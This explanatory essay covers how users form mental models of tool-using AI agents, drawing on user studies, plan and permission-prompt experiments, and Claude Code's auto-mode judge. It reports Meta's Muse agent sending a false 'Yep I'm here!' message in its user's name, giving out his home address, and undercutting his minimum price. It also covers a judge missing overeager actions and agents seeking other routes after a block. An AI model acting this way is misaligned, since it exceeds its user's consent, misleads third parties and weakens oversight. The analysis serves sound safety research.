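Much of the variation is harmless. In Yagubyan's tests, the final replies had identical wording less than 5% of the time, but they didn't need to match word for word. The inputs also varied, mostly in things like the phrasing of a search or a message, and this had no clear relation to success. Variation in the order of tools was a worse sign, since agents succeeded 90.2% of the time where the order was stable and 61.2% where it wasn't. Hard tasks could have caused both the changes in order and the failures, so making an agent follow a fixed order wouldn't necessarily help. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried something close to this by giving their three small models the same plan for every attempt, and found little consistent benefit.

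Agents can take very different paths to equally good work. *Dissecting Model Behavior through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 154,000 runs by coding agents. It measured how much of a known correct fix was still missing from the code at each step, from 1 at the start to 0 when all of it was there. The figure fell steadily in some runs but rose again in others, because the agent undid good work before coming back to it. Models with almost the same success rates differed in how much they backtracked, tested and edited, and these habits stayed much the same from one test to another. To a user who only wants the bug fixed, these differences matter only because they affect how long the run takes and how much it costs.

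The steps an agent takes matter more when they have lasting effects. Two runs may both put the right meeting in the calendar, but one may also email everyone invited. An average over all inputs can also hide such differences, because changing one field, the recipient's address, can do more harm than changing all the others.

It also matters when the user decides whether to believe the result. Both proofs in the theorem case might be correct, and a test that scored only outcomes would treat the two runs as equal, even though a program checked every step of one proof and nothing checked the other. A user who assumes the agent always checks will trust the unchecked proof more than it deserves.

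When a task only involves reading, a user can check the answer by asking again in a new conversation. If the question has one right answer and the two responses differ, at least one is wrong. If they agree, they could still both be wrong, because both runs may have read the same outdated page.

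## What users believe about tool-using agents, and what they would need to know

People base their mental model of an agent on other software, advertising and a few attempts of their own. Few run the same task ten times to find out how much its behavior varies.

### What first-time users expected

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people try an agent for the first time. Twenty of them already used generative AI daily or almost daily. In hour-long video calls, each participant thought aloud while doing two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on their own development. They used Manus, which shows the user its browser and files as it works, and Operator, which OpenAI has since merged into ChatGPT.

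Most participants got reasonable results and liked the agents. On a 100-point usability scale, average scores ranged from 69.2 for making slides with Operator to 90.6 for making them with Manus. Shome and colleagues chose tasks they knew the agents could do, and novelty may have raised the scores. But people who were happy with an agent often had little idea what it would do when they sent a request.

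Some participants hesitated to send a request at all, because they feared it would set off a lot of unnecessary work. Shome and colleagues call this "prompt gambling". One participant was "kind of afraid" to ask a question because the agent took so long. Others planned to lead the agent through the task one step at a time, so they typed only the first step, and the agent treated that as the whole job. Others wrote long, careful requests because they thought everything depended on getting the first one right.

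Many of these people were guessing how much the agent would do unasked, and some guessed far too low. One participant, whose agent had done the research by itself, said, "I thought I needed to give it source material for the slides". The participant was pleasantly surprised, but had still wrongly predicted where the contents of the slides would come from. Someone presenting their own company's figures might have been less pleased to find that the agent had added others from the web.

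"Computer use", the industry's name for agents operating a browser or desktop by clicking and typing, confused several participants. Operator couldn't make slides by itself, so it needed a website such as Google Slides, and it repeatedly asked users to take control of its browser and sign in. One participant had expected it to make the slides inside Operator, so they thought it was now asking them to make the slides themselves, and said "you're throwing the job back at me". Two others were surprised when an agent began writing the slides as web-page code, and one of them lost confidence in the result.

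Users might correct mistakes like these with practice, but only if they can see what went wrong. Fourteen of the 31 users encountered at least one operational error. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many users didn't notice that anything had failed. Some blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves. Users who misunderstand why a failure happened may end up with a worse mental model than before.

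Advertising does little to narrow users' guesses about what an agent will do. Shome and colleagues also reviewed the marketing of 102 commercial agents and found that 98 were advertised as retrieving information, 44 as giving recommendations and 36 as automating something. A buyer can learn from this that an agent retrieves information, but not which sources it uses or what stops it.

### What regular users understood about a search

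Experience helps users less than one might hope. For *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search*, Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 people from their networks who had regularly used chat assistants for searching over the previous year. Nearly all of those who gave their details had a master's degree, and on average the participants rated their technical knowledge at about 8 out of 10.

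Each participant did four search tasks with four versions of an assistant built on an early-2024 model of GPT-4. The plainest version showed only the answer. The second added a list of sources, and the third also showed the search query the assistant had made from the user's question. The fourth added a line stating whether the answer was in the source documents.

Most participants' mental models were too abstract to explain any particular search. Someone might know that an assistant "looks things up", for example, but be unable to work out why it returned five particular pages for a question. Many of these mental models were inaccurate, incomplete or both, and some were self-contradictory. Participants could picture the assistant's sources as both a shapeless mass of text and orderly databases. They worried about real and imagined limitations, and compensated by switching between the assistant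 and ordinary web search.

The extra information made the assistant easier to interpret only for people whose mental models were already fairly complete, and it lowered satisfaction. This makes sense for the line that showed the search query, which is useful to people who know that the assistant rewrites a question in light of the conversation before searching, but looks to others like a slightly odd version of what they just typed.

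The study, with 16 participants, is too small to show how common such confusion is. But its participants were better equipped than most people to understand a search assistant, and the assistant was simpler than today's agents, which can also buy things and send messages.

Neither study measured prediction directly. Shome and colleagues recorded what people said and did, and Degachi and colleagues added a questionnaire on how far the assistant had departed from expectations. A direct test would show people a request and an agent's tools, ask how likely the agent was to do a certain thing, such as search the web, and then run the agent many times. If a person answers with probability q and the agent does the thing in a share p of its runs, the average squared error of the prediction is

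p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right, (q − p)², comes from what the person doesn't know about the agent. The second, p(1 − p), comes from the agent's own variation and remains however much the person knows. If an agent checks its proofs in half of its runs, a perfectly informed user still has an error of 0.25 when predicting whether it will do so in the next run. A study that scored people's predictions without separating the two terms would count the agent's variation as user error.

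### What an adequate mental model contains

It would be unreasonable to ask users for much more technical knowledge. The design researcher Donald Norman argued in the 1980s that a mental model doesn't have to be technically accurate as long as it works for the person who has it. Plenty of people use a thermostat well without knowing what is inside it. According to studies that Degachi and colleagues review, many people have for decades used search engines with only a very simple idea of how they work.

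Search engines return links and leave the next step to the user. An agent takes that step itself, so a mental model that was good enough for using a search engine may be inadequate for an agent.

In a passage that Degachi and colleagues quote, Norman wrote that people form a mental model of a device "largely by interpreting its perceived actions". He used the term "system image" for everything through which a product presents itself, from its shape to its manual. Designers can convey their own understanding of a product to users only through this system image. An agent's system image is mostly a text box, which looks the same whether or not the agent can open a mailbox. Shome and colleagues conclude that the simple chat interface leaves too much to the user's imagination.

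The cases and experiments described so far suggest six questions that a working mental model of an agent has to answer:

1. What can it read, and under what conditions?
2. What can it change, and which changes will it make without asking?
3. What makes it use a tool?
4. Whose text can influence it?
5. How much do its runs differ?
6. What evidence will remain afterwards?

The answers can be short. For the agent that looked up the 9:15 train to Berlin, a user could say that it reads public web pages and changes nothing. It searches because the question is about tomorrow, and the railway, resellers and the search engine can all influence the agent. It will usually find the operator's fare but may quote another, and it links to the page. A user who knew this wouldn't foresee the exact fare, but no likely answer would greatly surprise them.

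The first question includes conditions because of cases like the leaf chart, in which ChatGPT could read the web but its code couldn't. The question about evidence helps users predict the next run, not the current one, because they can correct their beliefs only if they can find out what happened.

These questions leave out much that researchers care about, such as how a model represents its choice of tool. The answers depend on which accounts the user has connected.

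### How a keyboard sale went wrong

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto YouTuber who reviews consumer technology, wanted to sell a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. As an experiment, he let Muse, a personal agent Meta had launched earlier that month, handle his listings for the day. In *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026), he says he went into it "like a guinea pig".

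Muse accepted what Robb considered a lowball offer, agreed to a pickup and gave the buyer Robb's home address. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, reconstructs the evening from a message Muse later sent Robb. The buyer reached the building around 9:15pm and messaged several times, but nobody came down. At 9:27 Robb's account automatically replied "Yep I'm here!", although Robb wasn't available. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then sent an apology in Robb's name and offered to try again another day. Robb says he learned of all this only late that night.

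It was unclear at first how Muse had the address. Three weeks later, the Associated Press reported an explanation that Robb had received from Meta. According to Grantham-Philips (2026), in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, Robb had put his pickup address in a template for Muse to use when replying to interested buyers. He had also granted Muse "always allow" permissions when he first let it into his Marketplace profile. So Muse used information that he had given it for dealing with buyers, rather than finding the address in a private file or an old email.

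Robb had thought that Muse would check with him before it shared the address or accepted an offer, whatever permissions it had. This was reasonable, because Meta promised in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that the agent would check with people before "sensitive actions", such as sending an email or making a purchase. A reader could easily assume that telling a stranger where one lives was also a sensitive action.

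A separate system called Sentinel decides whether each action that Muse proposes is allowed, blocked, or needs the user's approval. Meta's executives worried that people who have to approve every small step would start approving them without reading. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) explains that Muse can therefore carry out lower-risk tasks without asking again if the user has already authorised them. So whether Muse asks a user before messaging a buyer depends on how the system classifies the message and what the user agreed to earlier.

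Before Meta explained the case, David Singleton of the Muse team said that whenever the team had looked into similar reports, it had found that Muse was following instructions and had correctly asked for permission. Robb objected that Muse hadn't asked him about the sale until the buyer was already there. Meta's later explanation makes these statements easier to reconcile. Muse had asked once, when Robb set it up, and he expected it to ask again.

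### The six questions applied to Muse

| Question | The answer in Robb's case | Could he have known it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| What can it read? | Buyers' messages, and a reply template with his pickup address | Yes, since he had supplied the address |
| What can it change? | It could accept offers, arrange pickups and write to buyers in his name, all without asking | Only if he understood what "always allow" covered |
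| What makes it use a tool? | A message from a buyer | Roughly |
| Whose text can influence it? | Any buyer's, besides his own and Meta's | Yes, if he thought of buyers in this way |
| How much do its runs differ? | Nobody outside Meta can say | No |
| What evidence will remain? | The messages, the rating and Muse's own account | Partly |

Robb's most expensive mistake was about which changes Muse would make without asking. He used Muse because it could write to buyers, but he misunderstood a condition that determined when it would act on its own. He could not have learned that condition from the list of connected apps or by looking at the template.

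The buyer's influence is easy to overlook because his messages were ordinary. He asked where to collect a keyboard, and his question led to a tool call that disclosed the address. His later messages, sent while he waited downstairs, presumably prompted the claim that Robb was at home. None of his messages contained a planted instruction of the kind that makes agents leak data, so a filter against such attacks would have caught nothing. An agent that negotiates a sale for its user continually reads messages from someone whose interests always differ from the user's.

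Variation between runs is the hardest of the six for a user to judge. Muse didn't follow all of Robb's other instructions either. For another item, it seems to have suggested that he would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set, which Meta acknowledged to the Associated Press was an error. One day's use can't show whether an agent makes such mistakes in one conversation out of ten or one out of ten thousand. Meta's help pages warn that Muse may "make mistakes or take unexpected actions", but the warning doesn't include a rate.

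Robb could quickly reconstruct the evening to the minute, but the evidence didn't show him why Muse hadn't asked him first. He learned the reason only after Meta contacted him, which it did after he had posted about the incident to a large audience. An ordinary user with the same problem might never have learned that a permission was the cause, and might have kept granting it.

This incident shows that a technically experienced user can know most of what an agent has access to and still be wrong about what the agent will do with that access. One incident can't establish how often Muse surprises people, and the explanation comes from the company whose product was involved, though Robb has accepted it.

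### Three ways to predict an agent

A user who wants to foresee an agent's actions can start from a list of what it can do. For Muse on Marketplace, the list would have included reading buyers' messages and the template, writing replies, agreeing on prices and arranging pickups, which covers every step of the keyboard sale. In other cases, such lists fail because an agent can do much more than its named tools suggest. This list would have been accurate, but Robb would still have been surprised, because the sale he wanted and the visit he didn't want involve the same actions. A user can learn from such a list that a buyer could get an address, but not whether that will happen before or after the user hears of the deal.

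People predict what a human assistant will do by considering the assistant's goal and assuming he or she will pursue it sensibly, rather than by consulting a list. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. It means treating something as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and expecting it to act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett's best-known example is a chess computer. An opponent can't trace what its program is doing, but can usually predict its moves well by assuming that it wants to win and will find the good moves. The opponent can do this without deciding whether the computer has an inner life.

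Dennett contrasted this with the design stance, in which one predicts that a thing will work as its makers intended, the way one trusts an alarm clock to ring at the set time. (There is also a physical stance, which predicts from the laws of physics and is hopeless for a chess program.)

People naturally take the intentional stance toward agents. One participant in the study by Shome and colleagues came to think of the agent "as if it were an administrative assistant", which was an improvement on thinking of it as a tool that users have to guide through each step. Meta encourages the comparison by advertising that talking to Muse is just like messaging another person.

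In the keyboard sale, the stance's predictions depend on what the user thinks the agent wants. If it only wants to sell the keyboard, giving the buyer the address is the obvious next step. Even "Yep I'm here!" serves that aim, because it keeps an impatient buyer from leaving. But a human assistant would also want things nobody had written into the task. Most would tell their employer that a stranger was coming to the house, and wouldn't say the employer was home without knowing whether that was true.

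Robb's prediction depended on these unwritten norms, which Dennett's method doesn't supply. They come from the extra assumption that the agent shares the manners of a decent human assistant. In this case, a user who had made the cruder assumption that the agent cared only about selling would have predicted better.

The $100 error fits neither assumption. No sensible seller's agent, polite or not, tells a buyer that the seller will take less than the minimum. When a chess computer makes a move that no rational player would make, Dennett would advise dropping the intentional stance and asking how the machine might be malfunctioning. Users of agents have to do this fairly often, but they usually know too little about the agent's design to do it well.

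Expectations of this kind are still worth keeping. Developers train models to follow human norms, and an assistant that needed a written rule against every rude or reckless act would be useless. The expectations hold most of the time, but a user can't tell beforehand which of them will fail.

One can also stop trying to predict the agent's choice and limit the damage that any choice could do. Let A be the access that the user grants, R(A) the set of actions that the agent could then take, and H(a) the harm that an action a would cause. The user grants A only if

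max H(a) over all a in R(A) ≤ L

where L is the greatest harm that the user is prepared to accept. No probability appears in this rule, so the user doesn't need to know how the agent tends to behave. Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, recommends something similar when she tells Grantham-Philips that using an agent is like giving somebody one's keys and a to-do list, and that the risk depends on which keys.

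This works best for the address. If Robb had put a nearby café in the template and kept his address to himself, Muse couldn't have used that template to send anyone to his door, however it understood "always allow". But the limit would have had to cover everything connected to the agent, because a mailbox full of delivery confirmations also contains a home address. It would also have had to be in place from the start. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto points out that an agent with access to a credit card can read the whole transaction history within seconds, and that the user can withdraw access later but can't take back what the agent has already seen.

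The minimum price was an instruction that the model could get wrong, so it wasn't a limit in the formula's sense. It would have been one if a check outside the model had blocked any offer below the set amount. After the incident, Robb gave Muse another instruction, never to agree to a pickup without checking with him. He later imposed a limit by disconnecting Muse from most of his apps.

Strict limits make an agent less useful. An agent without the address can't finish arranging a pickup at the seller's home, and one that can't send messages can't sell anything. For an agent with access to a full mailbox or the right to run code, the worst action in R(A) is so bad that a cautious user who applied the rule literally would never grant access. Users who do grant it are relying on the agent not to take that action, so they again have to predict its behaviour. The rule also protects only against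 harms the user has thought of, and a seller worried about his address might not consider that the agent could send an untrue message in his name.

Users can probably predict an agent's ordinary steps best by expecting it to act like a sensible assistant, for example by answering a buyer within the hour. That expectation is a poor basis for anything the user couldn't bear to have happen even once. Limiting what the agent can do is much safer in those cases, and users need a list of its capabilities mainly to decide where to set the limit.

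### When an update makes a correct belief wrong

Even if a user has learned all this about an agent correctly, the next version may behave differently. Shome and colleagues note that an update can improve an AI model yet disrupt the user's mental model of it, leaving the user less successful than before.

Gagan Bansal, Besmira Nushi and colleagues studied this effect in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), before agents of the present kind existed. In their setting, an AI system gives recommendations and a person decides when to accept them. The person gradually learns where the system goes wrong. To measure how far an update respects what the person has learned, they defined its compatibility as

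C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version got right)

In an invented example, the old version of a system is right in 80 cases out of 100. Its user has learned to recognise the other 20 and handles them correctly without it, so together they get all 100 right. The new version is right in 90 cases. It fixes 18 of the old errors but makes 8 new ones in cases the old version got right, so its compatibility is 72/80, or 0.9. The user still trusts the system in all 80 of those cases and so accepts 8 wrong answers. The combined result falls from 100 to 92, even though the system has become more accurate.

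Bansal, Nushi and colleagues found that such losses could occur, and that ordinary retraining didn't produce compatible updates on the three tasks they tried. They proposed a training method that penalises new errors more heavily, which lets developers trade a little accuracy for fewer surprises.

An update to an agent can change what it does as well as how often it is right. A user who relies on being asked before anything important happens would want to know how often the new version still asks in situations where the old one did. Even if it nearly always does, the exceptions could include the one that matters. It also matters whether the agent starts asking more or less. If Meta made Muse ask before giving out any address, a user who expected it to go ahead would be briefly annoyed. If Muse stopped asking in some situation where it used to, nothing would alert the user, who might learn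 that it had given out their address only when a stranger came to the door.

Users' beliefs about an agent can also go out of date when the agent hasn't changed, because other companies decide what it may do on their sites. Constantin reported that within weeks of the launch, Amazon had blocked Muse from shopping on its site. According to Axios, the restaurant booking service Resy has made clear that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. A user who doesn't know this risks losing their account as well as the booking. In October, Apple announced new controls on what agents can reach on Macs.

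The user's own conversations change how the agent behaves too. Meta advertises that Muse learns from them and can act on details that a person has mentioned only once. This can be useful, as when Muse takes a dinner guest's allergy into account in suggesting a menu. But the same request can get a different response in November than it did in September, and the user may have forgotten the remark that caused the change. Users can tell Muse to forget specific things it has learned, but they need to remember that it learned them.

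## How tool lists, plans and permission prompts inform the user beforehand

A product can show users some of what they need to know before the agent acts. It can list the agent's tools during setup, show a plan after the user describes a task, and prompt for permission just before a step. Users can also remove some of the agent's access, which leaves them less to predict.

### Tool lists and agent cards

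Most products list the services a user has connected, often just by name, so the entry "calendar" covers both reading events and sending invitations. Claude's apps also let users choose whether to always allow each action, require approval for it or block it, according to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*. A user might let the agent read their calendar freely but require approval for every invitation it sends.

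A useful entry would state more than that. One for an invented calendar connector might look like this:

| What the entry states | Calendar connector |
|---|---|
| What the agent can read | The title, time, guests and notes of every event, past and future |
| What it can change | It can create, move and delete events, and send invitations |
| When it asks first | Before it sends an invitation, but not before it moves an event without guests |
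| When the tool doesn't work | On calendars that colleagues share as "busy" or "free" only |
| Whose text comes in | That of anyone who can send the user an invitation |
| What the user can undo | Deletions for 30 days, invitations never |

A user could work out from this entry that a stranger can put text where the agent may read it by sending a calendar invitation, which few people would guess from the connector's name. The user couldn't learn from the entry when the agent will open the calendar, or what it might do with the calendar and a mailbox together.

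A user with twelve connectors that offer eight tools each would have 96 such entries to read. At 80 words each, they would run to nearly 7,700 words without covering the 4,560 possible pairs of tools. Nobody could write a complete entry for a code interpreter. Bansal and colleagues therefore prefer short notices inside the product to a document that users have to look up. They cite earlier research in which clinicians wanted to know from the start what an AI model was good at and where it struggled. People who don't get this information tend to experiment instead, and can form a wrong mental model.

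There is little direct evidence on whether better tool-list entries help people predict what an agent will do, but there is some that people experiment with agents. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 12 people using the Microsoft research prototype of that name. All 12 had some familiarity with agents and got a short introduction to the prototype's features. Eight still gave it requests they weren't sure it could handle, partly to find out what it could do.

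### Plans the user can edit

A plan covers one task, so it can be much more specific than a tool list. In Magentic-UI, a lead agent asks a question if the request is unclear, searches the web if it needs to, and then writes a plan in ordinary sentences. For a request to collect recent papers in a spreadsheet, the plan has one step for finding the papers and another for creating the file. The user can rewrite the steps, ask for changes or request a new plan, and no step starts until they accept the plan. A plan written as a computer program would be more flexible, but most users couldn't check it.

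Users can correct a plan even when their request was clear. In one of the paper's examples, someone asks for a charger for a Surface laptop, and the agent might reasonably plan to look on Amazon. A user who knows that only Microsoft's shop sells the official charger can change that step before the agent starts shopping. Seven of the 12 people in the study talked about changing plans in this way, usually to add their preferences. Four found that the agent followed its plans, while three were disappointed that it hadn't taken their changes into account.

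The best source of evidence on whether plans improve trust and accuracy is a larger experiment, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), in which 248 people did six everyday tasks with an agent in a simulated environment. The tasks included exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, setting alarms and planning a trip to Japan. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or correct each action as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and some could do neither.

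| What participants could control | Average plan quality (1 to 5) | Tasks with a correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8 | 54% |
| The actions | 3.8 | 53% |
| The plan | 3.6 | 47% |
| Both | 3.7 | 56% |

The differences in correct results were too small to rule out chance. Editing slightly lowered the average quality of the plans, because people damaged good plans more than they repaired bad ones. The agent's original plan for the alarms was perfect and led to a correct result 95% of the time when participants controlled nothing. That fell to 75% when they could edit the plan but not the actions. Taking part also made the work more mentally demanding and left people less confident.

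He and colleagues chose three tasks for which the agent's plan was sound and three for which it was flawed, and asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Averaging the published figures for the 127 people who couldn't edit the plans gives 87% trust in both the sound and the flawed plans. Reading the plans evidently didn't help these people tell which ones were flawed.

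That comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because a flawed plan didn't always cause a failure. The credit card plan still produced the right result 78% of the time without any help, but the currency plan failed every time unless somebody changed it. The user wanted two trades, and the plan put both into a single step. Since the software turned each step into exactly one action, one of the trades never happened. A tutorial had explained this rule, and splitting the step in two would have fixed the plan, but only 10% to 13% of the participants who could edit it got a correct result.

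The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old, and a current model would make fewer such mistakes. The finding about trust probably holds up better, because it concerns how people read plans. A stronger model's plan would look at least as plausible, and its flaws, though rarer, might be harder to spot.

### When the results don't fit the plan

Even a perfect plan leaves out details that matter. In a study by He and colleagues, the agent failed in 235 of the 717 cases where the plan was as good as it could be. It chose the wrong kind of action in only 2.6% of those failures. In nearly half, it chose the right kind but got an input wrong, such as a date or an amount, and in nearly all the rest it failed to produce a usable action. Users who had read the plan would have known fairly well what kinds of action to expect, but not the details that decided whether the agent succeeded.

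Some details don't exist yet when the agent writes its plan. For the trip to Japan, the agent planned to request suggested itineraries and then select one. It often selected an itinerary that didn't match the request. Only 6% of the trips came out right when participants had no control, compared with 22% to 23% when they could check each action. Nobody could have caught the mistake by reading the plan, because the itineraries came back only after the agent had started.

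The same is true of any plan that depends on material the agent hasn't fetched yet. Suppose the plan for the Berlin trip is to find the fare for the 9:15 and buy the ticket. If the railway has cancelled the train, the plan the user approved doesn't cover what the agent should do next. It could stop, ask, or buy a ticket for the 10:05.

In the experiment by He and colleagues, nobody could change a plan once the agent had begun to carry it out. One participant would have preferred to plan, test, observe the result and then plan again. Magentic-UI works more like this, checking before each action whether the plan still fits and, if not, writing a new one for the user to approve. On a test of small web puzzles, it replanned in 52.9% of tasks. That is an extreme case, since failure is clear in those puzzles and the agent keeps trying, but a user who had approved only the first plan would often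 have approved one that the agent then abandoned.

A plan that covered every possibility in advance would need 4³, or 64, branches for just three searches that could each return four kinds of result. Approving a range of outcomes is more practical. The user might tell the agent to buy a ticket if it costs less than €40 and the train leaves before ten, and otherwise to ask. The user then knows in which cases to expect a question, but not which train the agent will choose.

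Anthropic describes an agent that runs into such a gap while submitting receipts from a business trip. The expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly limit, and the agent doesn't know what the limit is. It could look up the expense policy on the employer's shared drive, but that wasn't in the plan, so it asks first. Developers have to train the model to distinguish questions of fact that it can settle itself from questions that depend on what the user wants.

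Occasional help during a task can greatly improve an agent's results. Mozannar and colleagues tested this on 162 research tasks, with a language model playing the user. When the simulated user had a human-written solution plan to draw on, the share of tasks completed rose from 30.3% to 51.9%, although the agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks. Part of the gain came from tasks where the agent had no answer and the simulated user supplied one. The test measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show that taking part helps people predict what the agent will do.

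### Permission prompts and what people do with them

A permission prompt is the most precise of these notices. It shows one action, such as a command or a message, and if the user approves, the agent does exactly that. The prompt usually doesn't show the action's consequences or what the agent will do afterwards. A user who can't read shell commands may not even know what the current one does.

Products differ in what triggers a permission prompt. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that browser agents tend to ask only before risky steps such as logins and payments. Magentic-UI's developers have marked each type of action as always, sometimes or never irreversible. Uploading a file always triggers a prompt,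 and scrolling never does. Clicks can have very different effects, so a language model judges whether each one needs a prompt.

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The figure was 93% in an earlier Anthropic post. Users may be approving prompts without reading them, but careful users would also approve 97% if that share of the requests were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them, which suggests that they look at plans more closely, though they may also reject a plan because they want a different approach.

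In one experiment, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. At some point, the text of one permission prompt changed to a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the time when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than usual because a mistake in the artificial environment couldn't hurt their own projects. Anthropic also published the results to support a change to its product. But the artificial setting alone doesn't easily explain the decline within sessions, since it stayed the same throughout.

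Many users switch off some or all of the permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Some rules that users write are also broader than they look. For example, a rule that lets the agent run Python without asking lets it run any program it can write in Python.

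More experienced users let agents run without approvals more often, but they also interrupt them more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to 9%. They seem to move from checking each action beforehand to watching and stepping in. That can work well for editing code, where a user can usually reverse a bad change, but it doesn't help with an email, which has already been sent by the time the user sees it.

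### Forty prompts a day

Suppose an agent asks for permission 40 times a day and one of the requests is harmful. The user reads one prompt in ten, picked at random, and approves the others unread. Even if they always recognise the harmful request when they read it, the chance that they miss it is

1 − 4/40 = 0.9,

or 90%. The testers in Anthropic's experiment missed 86.4%, though some of them may have read the command and failed to see the danger.

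Now suppose the agent asks only about actions that are irreversible or likely to surprise the user, and that this leaves four prompts a day. The user can read all four with no more effort than before. But the product now has to recognise the harmful action as one worth asking about. If it does so with probability r, and the user reads any given prompt with probability e, then

P(miss) = 1 − r × e

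| Prompts a day | Product flags the harmful action (r) | User reads the prompt (e) | Harmful action gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, for everything | 100% | 10% | 90% |
| 4, perfect selection | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 4, imperfect selection | 83% | 100% | 17% |
| 4, imperfect selection | 83% | 50% | 58.5% |
| 4, imperfect selection | 83% | 10% | 91.7% |

The 83% comes from a test of an automated judge, described below. If users still read one prompt in ten out of habit, showing fewer prompts makes matters slightly worse, because some harmful actions no longer trigger a prompt. Fewer prompts help once users read more than about 12% of them. The decline from 17% to 5% among the testers suggests that people read more carefully when they have seen fewer prompts.

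In a sample of nearly a million tool calls that Anthropic's customers made through its programming interface, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that made 500 calls a day and asked permission only for irreversible ones would ask about four times a day. However, the 0.8% figure relies on Claude's classification of the calls. Almost half of the calls also came from software engineering, so an agent that mostly writes to people would have to ask more often.

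Too few prompts can be as bad as too many. Bansal and colleagues imagine an agent that frees up server space by deleting files nobody has opened for a while. It doesn't ask first, and some of the files turn out to be important project documents that the user had meant to review. They also describe an agent that asks about tone and length every time it drafts a routine email, although the user has already answered. Both agents would do better if they asked only about what was new or hard to undo.

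People disagree about when an agent should ask permission. In the Magentic-UI study, half of the participants thought the agent didn't need to ask before putting something in a shopping cart, but two preferred more prompts than were strictly necessary. Participants were more supportive of prompts before payments, emails and subscriptions. Four also wanted an option besides yes and no that let them tell the agent what to do instead.

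### Who decides what is surprising?

Developers can often say in advance whether an action is irreversible, but whether it is surprising depends on the user. One way to measure the surprise of an action a is

S(a) = −log₂ q(a)

where q(a) is the probability that the user would have given it beforehand. An action the user thought had an even chance of happening scores 1 bit, and one they thought had a chance of one in a thousand scores about 10.

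The agent doesn't know q, and its own policy π can give a high probability to an action the user would never have expected. When Muse gave Matt Robb's address to the keyboard buyer, that may well have been its most probable next step in arranging a pickup. An agent that asked only before actions it rarely takes would have sent the address without asking. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents should model what the user expects and use that model to decide when to explain themselves, but the model would often be wrong, especially for new users.

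Agents already decide for themselves when to stop and ask. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In Magentic-UI, the lead agent reads a short description of each member of its team, including the user, who is described as able to help with unclear requests and captchas. Under that description, the agent should do its best with the other members before turning to the user. Mozannar and colleagues chose this wording by trying the system out, since nobody has a reliable measure of the right moment to interrupt. The description partly explains why the agent asks so rarely, but users don't normally see it.

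An overeager agent doesn't detect when it has gone too far, so Claude Code's auto mode uses a separate model to decide whether actions can go ahead. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this model checks most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools, but not file reads or edits inside the project. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so those can't sway its decision.

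On 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, the judge missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but treated the user as having agreed to it. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the judge treated this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work. It is often harder to tell whether someone has consented to an action than whether the action is risky, and Robb and Muse had much the same problem with "always allow".

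In the experiment with the testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that people had mostly approved. It has been the default for new sessions on most of Claude Code's individual and team plans since August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps. Auto mode is probably safer for someone who approved everything anyway, but Anthropic calls it "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

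Auto mode also leaves the user knowing less beforehand, so an agent can become safer without becoming easier to predict. The user learns of an action from a permission prompt even if they approve it, whereas an automatic check usually happens out of sight. When the judge blocks an action, Claude normally looks for another way to do the task, which the user may not foresee either. Claude Code goes back to asking for approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session.

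### Narrower access

Taking away a tool makes an agent easier to predict because the user no longer has to judge how likely the agent is to use it. However, the agent can then no longer do tasks that require that tool.

| Limit | What the user can rule out | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A read-only connector | Changes to that account | The user has to make every change by hand |
| A separate account, such as a card with a €50 limit | Any larger purchase on that card | Setting it up, and bigger purchases |
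| A list of approved websites | Visits to other sites without the user's consent | More questions when the answer is elsewhere |
| Web search switched off | Replies based on pages the user hasn't seen, if the agent has no other way to fetch text | Up-to-date information |

Switching search off makes an agent's sources easier to name but can make its answers much less accurate. In tests by Hu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 got many more questions about facts that change over time wrong without OpenAI's search.

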